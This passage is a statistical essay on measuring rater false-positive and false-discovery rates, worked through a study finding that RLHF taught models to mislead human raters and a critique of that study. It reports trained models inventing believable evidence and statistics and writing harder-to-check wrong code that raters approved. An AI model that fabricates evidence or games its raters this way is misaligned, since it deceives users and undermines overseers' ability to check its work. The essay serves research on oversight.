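Zhang examined all 2,821 under written rules and confirmed 1,342, or 47.6%, as wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions in the reference solution, or time limits. For one problem about runs of capital letters, the reference solution had a bug, so 48 of 102 tests had incorrect expected answers. Another problem specified a function on whole numbers, but three of its tests used decimals. The tests caused all 97 apparent false positives on that problem.

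The labels took several attempts to get right. The confirmed share was 68.8% under the first set of rules and 59.9% under a later set, then fell to 47.6%. Audits of two other models gave 45.4% and 62.8%, although the second audit was less thorough.

The survey's summary combines two different samples. The 15.3% comes from programs that the model wrote before training, and the "about half" comes from programs that earned rewards during training, so halving the 15.3% would be a mistake. For the earlier sample, Zhang gives 13.7% after excluding faulty tests and similar problems. The 15.3% is probably an FDR, not the FPR that the survey's wording suggests, because Zhang measures leaks as a share of the programs that pass the original tests.

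The audit doesn't report the share of correct programs that the second set of tests rejects, so we can't get ε from it. But even a small ε can have an effect this large. In the 90% row of the table, 57% of the apparent false positives are really correct outputs, close to the 52% that Zhang could not confirm as wrong.

A practical remedy is to recheck the outputs labeled wrong. Rechecking only the ones raters approved would remove labeling mistakes from the numerator of the FPR but leave some in the denominator, so a random sample of the ones raters rejected also needs rechecking.

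### How many wrong outputs are enough

The better the model, the less precise the FPR estimate from a random sample. The table shows the 95% interval for the FPR when raters approve half of the wrong outputs in a random sample of 1,000 outputs.

| Accuracy | Wrong outputs | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 46% to 54% |
| 80% | 200 | 43% to 57% |
| 95% | 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 98.8% | 12 | 25% to 75% |

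The calculation adds two approvals and two rejections to the data before applying the usual formula, which makes it more reliable for small samples. (Lee and colleagues use a version of this adjustment.) For 6 approvals among 12 wrong outputs, the adjusted share is 8/16, and the interval is

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/16) = 0.5 ± 0.245

An FPR of 50% measured on 12 wrong outputs is compatible with raters missing anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of mistakes. A very small sample can contain no false positives even when they are common. Zhang notes that finding none among four passing programs is still compatible with a true share of 60%.

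The FDR from the same sample looks much more precise. With a TPR of 90%, the raters approve 895 outputs, including the 6 wrong ones, so the FDR is 0.7%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 1.5%. We can learn almost nothing from this narrow interval about how well raters catch mistakes.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the FPR from 50% to 60%, a study needs about 385 wrong outputs from each checkpoint. A model with 95% accuracy would have to produce about 7,700 outputs to yield that many wrong ones. If unit tests provide the gold labels, generating and labeling these outputs may take little work, and the raters need to see only the wrong outputs and a similar number of correct ones.

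These intervals assume that every verdict is independent. But wrong answers to the same question often share a mistake, and one lenient rater can affect many verdicts. In Zhang's audit, treating all 2,821 programs as independent would give an interval of about 46% to 49% for the confirmed share. Resampling whole problems gave 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as the interval from 66 independent programs. A study of raters should likewise resample questions, and raters too if there are enough of them.

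### What a report should contain

For each checkpoint, a report should give at least the four counts in the two-by-two table, the sampling plan with its weights, the source of the gold labels, and intervals for the rates. A small table is enough to report these for the case that hides exploitation.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 400 | 720 |
| Correct and rejected | 100 | 80 |
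| Wrong and approved | 150 | 120 |
| Wrong and rejected | 350 | 80 |
| Sampling | Random, all weights 1 | Random, all weights 1 |
| Gold labels | Unit tests, with a manual recheck | Unit tests, with a manual recheck |
| FPR (95% interval) | 30% (26% to 34%) | 60% (53% to 67%) |
| FDR (95% interval) | 27.3% (24% to 31%) | 14.3% (12% to 17%) |

A reader can calculate every rate discussed so far from the four counts and the weights, whatever the authors call them. If several raters judge each output, the report should state whether it counts outputs or individual verdicts. It should also explain how it handles missing verdicts. For example, Zhou and colleagues counted half an approval when a verifier gave no usable verdict.

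*Checking the Checkers* recommends a longer reporting protocol for training with automatic verifiers. The protocol includes the FPR and the false-negative rate (1 − TPR), or else J with an interval, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. It also includes audited reference labels, published verdicts, the rate of invalid responses, and attempts to fool verifiers that are language models. Most of this would also suit studies of human raters.

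But J alone is not enough to detect exploitation. If the FPR rises from 30% to 50% and the TPR from 80% to 100%, J stays at 0.5 even though raters now miss half of the mistakes instead of three in ten. The protocol also doesn't require reporting the four counts or the sampling weights. A reader could reconstruct the counts if the verdicts and gold labels were both published, but without the weights, they could still mistake a balanced sample's 40% for the FDR that users face.

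## Worked case: the study that found RLHF misleads human raters

In a study published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a language model's outputs from before and after RLHF. The study reports that the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs that people approved, rose after RLHF. It doesn't report the false-discovery rate (FDR), the share of approved outputs that were wrong, but a rough estimate from its other figures shows that this rose too.

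The false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate moved in the same direction because training hardly changed the model's accuracy. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), argued that faults in the training setup kept accuracy flat. Without those faults, the two rates could have moved in opposite directions.

### Tasks, models and rewards

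One task used questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues reduced the answer choices from four to two, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to imitate existing answers and arguments.

The other task was to write Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises. The starting model for this task was Deepseek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on the solutions in APPS.

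The researchers ran RLHF twice for question answering, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments. The general one learned from 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

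### The raters and the cut-off for approval

Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including people who simply agreed with the model. Unscreened raters would probably have had a higher FPR.

Each rater had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten to judge a program, and gave their confidence that it was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as a rejection. The FPR can therefore rise either because raters stop noticing mistakes or because wrong outputs that used to leave them unsure now convince them.

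The pay discouraged raters from choosing "unsure". For programs, a right verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater with probability p of being right could expect 1 + 8p dollars from claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p from claiming 75%, so full confidence paid more whenever p was above one in six. The stated confidences are therefore poor estimates of probability, as the researchers warn. This affects the FPR less because it depends only on whether the confidence was above 50%.

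### The 250 questions

On 200 of the 250 questions, the starting model and the trained model were either both right or both wrong. Wen and colleagues balanced these cases, with about 100 of each. On the other 50 questions, exactly one model was right.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" calculates the FPR only on questions that both models got wrong, which leaves about 100 questions. This makes the comparison unusually close for question answering, because each question has only two choices, so both models gave the same wrong answer and only their arguments differ. The comparison is less close for programming, since two wrong programs can fail in quite different ways.

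The other measures (accuracy, the approval rate and the raters' overall error rate) cover all 250 questions. The researchers reweighted these to undo the effects of the sampling.

### How much the false-positive rate rose

The FPR rose in all three settings.

| Setting | FPR before RLHF | FPR after RLHF | Rise in points | Rough 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 11 to 38 |
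| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 10 to 37 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 5 to 32 |

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues give the increases in FPR as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The relative increases are 59% and 62%. Someone who took "24.1%" as a relative increase would think the FPR rose from 41.0% to about 51%, when it actually rose to 65.1%.

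The intervals in the last column are estimates that assume 100 wrong outputs from each model and independent verdicts. For programming, the standard error of the rise is

√(0.296 × 0.704/100 + 0.479 × 0.521/100) = 0.068

and 1.96 times this is 13.3 points. The real number of questions must have been slightly different, because 65.1% is not a whole number of verdicts out of 100. Pairing the two models' outputs on each question would probably narrow the intervals. Allowing for differences between raters would widen them, especially for programming, where there were only ten.

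The evidence for a rise is therefore fairly strong in each setting, but the size of the rise is uncertain. A sample this large has about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point rise and would usually miss a 10-point one.

Wen and colleagues also compared each rater's overall error rate on the two models. It rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The p-values for the average increase were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The overall error rate includes rejections of correct outputs, so these are not tests of the FPR.

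### Evidence that the outputs changed, not the raters

The raters did not know which model had written an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. They also seem to have tried equally hard with both models. For question answering, they used the full three minutes for both. For programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

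The outputs had changed in ways that could explain the result. The starting model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or relied on invented evidence that had little to do with the question. The trained model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments consistently supported one answer. In one case it made up statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

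In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The starting model's program was still easier to reject, because its clear structure showed where the error was.

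Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had raters judge the models' answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the FPR rose much less than it did under the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, caused most of the increase.

The approval rate would have been misleading here, because it rose only slightly or fell while the models became more accurate. On the question-answering task, this training improved the model's answers but not its arguments, so raters often chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection even when the answer is right.

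### Recovering the false-discovery rate

The published figures lead to the FDR through the raters' error rate, E. Raters make an error when they approve a wrong output or reject a correct one, so

E = (1 − a)f + a(1 − h)

The approval rate is A = (1 − a)f + ah. Adding the two equations removes h:

E + A = 2(1 − a)f + a

The wrong-and-approved share is therefore

(1 − a)f = (E + A − a)/2

For the 1,000 outputs in the two-by-two table, E is 22%, A is 70% and a is 80%, so the formula gives (22 + 70 − 80)/2 = 6%, which matches the table.

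The same equation applies to changes in these rates. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues found that the error rate rose by 7.4 points and approval by 9.4, while accuracy fell by 1.8. The wrong-and-approved share therefore rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points. If accuracy had not changed, the rise would have been 8.4 points.

The paper's text describes the change in accuracy in the other two settings as slight but gives no figure. Treating it as zero gives rises of 10.8 points for the task-specific reward and 14.4 points for programming. Subtracting the change in wrong approvals from the change in all approvals gives the change in correct approvals.

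| Change per 1,000 outputs | All approvals | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +94 | +93 | +1 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +60 | +108 | −48 |
| Programming | +143 | +144 | about 0 |

With the general reward and in programming, almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, raters approved fewer correct answers than before. The FDR must have risen in all three settings, because raters approved more wrong outputs but few or no additional correct ones.

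Finding the level of the FDR means dividing the wrong-and-approved share by the approval rate:

FDR = (E + A − a)/(2A) = 1/2 + (E − a)/(2A)

The paper's graphs show the levels of approval and accuracy. The approval rate matters little in this study because the raters' error rate was close to the model's accuracy, which keeps the FDR near one half at any plausible approval rate. Accuracy matters more, and according to Chandna and colleagues, the starting models were about 52% accurate on the questions and about 35% accurate on the programming problems.

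| Setting | Approval before RLHF (assumed range) | FDR before RLHF | FDR after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 50% to 70% | 39% to 42% | 48% to 49% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 50% to 70% | 41% to 44% | 54% to 56% |
| Programming | 35% to 55% | 45% to 47% | 58% to 61% |

An error of one point in the accuracy would shift these figures by about one point in the opposite direction.

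After training with the task-specific reward, the FDR was higher than the model's own error rate of about 48%, so an answer the raters approved was less likely to be right than one chosen at random. J, the TPR minus the FPR, was therefore negative, and using these raters' verdicts directly as the reward would probably have made the model less accurate. The raters judged 58.5% of the answers wrongly, which is worse than guessing, although a sample of 250 questions is only just large enough to show this.

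### Why the published FPR does not fit the formula

Readers can't calculate the FDR by putting the published FPR straight into the formula. The formula requires the FPR for all of a model's wrong outputs, but the published FPR leaves out mistakes on questions that the other model got right. The formula also requires the TPR, which the published results do not include.

The starting model for question answering shows that the FPR depends on the questions included. It was the same model in both comparisons, but its FPR was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. Each figure covers only questions that the trained model in that comparison also got wrong. (With about 100 questions in each, chance alone could also produce a gap this large.)

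If accuracy is unchanged, the rise in the FPR across all wrong outputs can be estimated by dividing the rise in the share of outputs that are both wrong and approved by the share that are wrong. For the task-specific reward, this gives 10.8/48, or about 23 points. The estimate for the general reward also accounts for the small fall in accuracy.

| Setting | Published rise, questions both models got wrong | Estimated rise, all wrong outputs |
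|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 24.1 points | about 23 points |
| Questions, general reward | 23.5 points | about 17 points |
| Programming | 18.3 points | about 22 points |

So the main finding does not depend on the choice of questions, though the size of the effect does to some extent.

### The critique of the training

To build on the study, Chandna and colleagues first repeated its question-answering experiment with the general reward, using the original code. As in the original, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each chose a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The original starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

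They traced this to the model's input. During training, the code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it classified roughly 86% to 88% of the cut passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had to guess.

The reward models scored each argument using the question, the two choices and the argument itself, but not the passage. They therefore had little information to show whether an argument was correct, and could reward it for merely sounding right. With both faults present, the model had almost no way to raise its score except by becoming more persuasive.

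Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that could take longer inputs. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions, but they did not test which.

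These experiments weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people, but they include no human raters, so they don't measure an FPR. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. That is reasonable, but an increase in accuracy does not rule out exploitation. The repaired model's remaining mistakes might be more convincing than before, less convincing, or about the same.

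The critique raises doubt about how far the result applies to models whose training lets them learn the right answer. It does not overturn the original verdicts, since raters had the passage in front of them and did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers.

The programming result is less vulnerable to criticism. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But the critics doubted that these limits explained most of the effect.

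### The reply

The original researchers replied that they had designed the reward models to be flawed in order to imitate flawed supervision, since people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article. They had not told the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded any. They defended the shortened passages by pointing out that popular training software often cuts inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

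The first author also told the critics that the human judges behind the task-specific reward model had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

The reply is fairly convincing that the deception was unintended, but less convincing that the training was realistic. The reward model was supposed to stand in for hurried raters, but it had no access to the passage, while the study's raters had three minutes with it. Cutting inputs may be common, but a developer who noticed that this had made most questions unanswerable would presumably fix it.

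### What the rates might have shown if accuracy had risen

The faults also made the study easier to interpret because they kept accuracy nearly constant. In the repaired training, accuracy rose by 23 points, enough to make the false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate diverge.

Nobody has measured how raters would judge the repaired model, but the original figures allow a hypothetical calculation. Suppose the starting model's FPR of about 47% in the general-reward comparison holds for all of its wrong answers. With an accuracy of 52% and a rater error rate of 40.8%, the TPR must be about 65%. The table applies these rates to the accuracies that Chandna and colleagues measured, and adds two cases in which training makes wrong answers more convincing.

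| Per 1,000 answers | Accuracy | FPR | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 47% | 240 | 319 | 43% |
| After, equally convincing mistakes | 72% | 47% | 132 | 468 | 22% |
| After, FPR as high as in the original study | 72% | 70% | 196 | 468 | 30% |
| After, raters approve every wrong answer | 72% | 100% | 280 | 468 | 37% |

If wrong answers were no more convincing than before, the FDR would fall by about half, from 43% to 22%. If training raised the FPR to 70%, as in the original experiment, the FDR would still fall, but only to 30%.

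Even if raters approved every wrong answer, the FDR would reach only 37%. It would return to 43% only if they also approved about 52% of correct answers instead of 65%.
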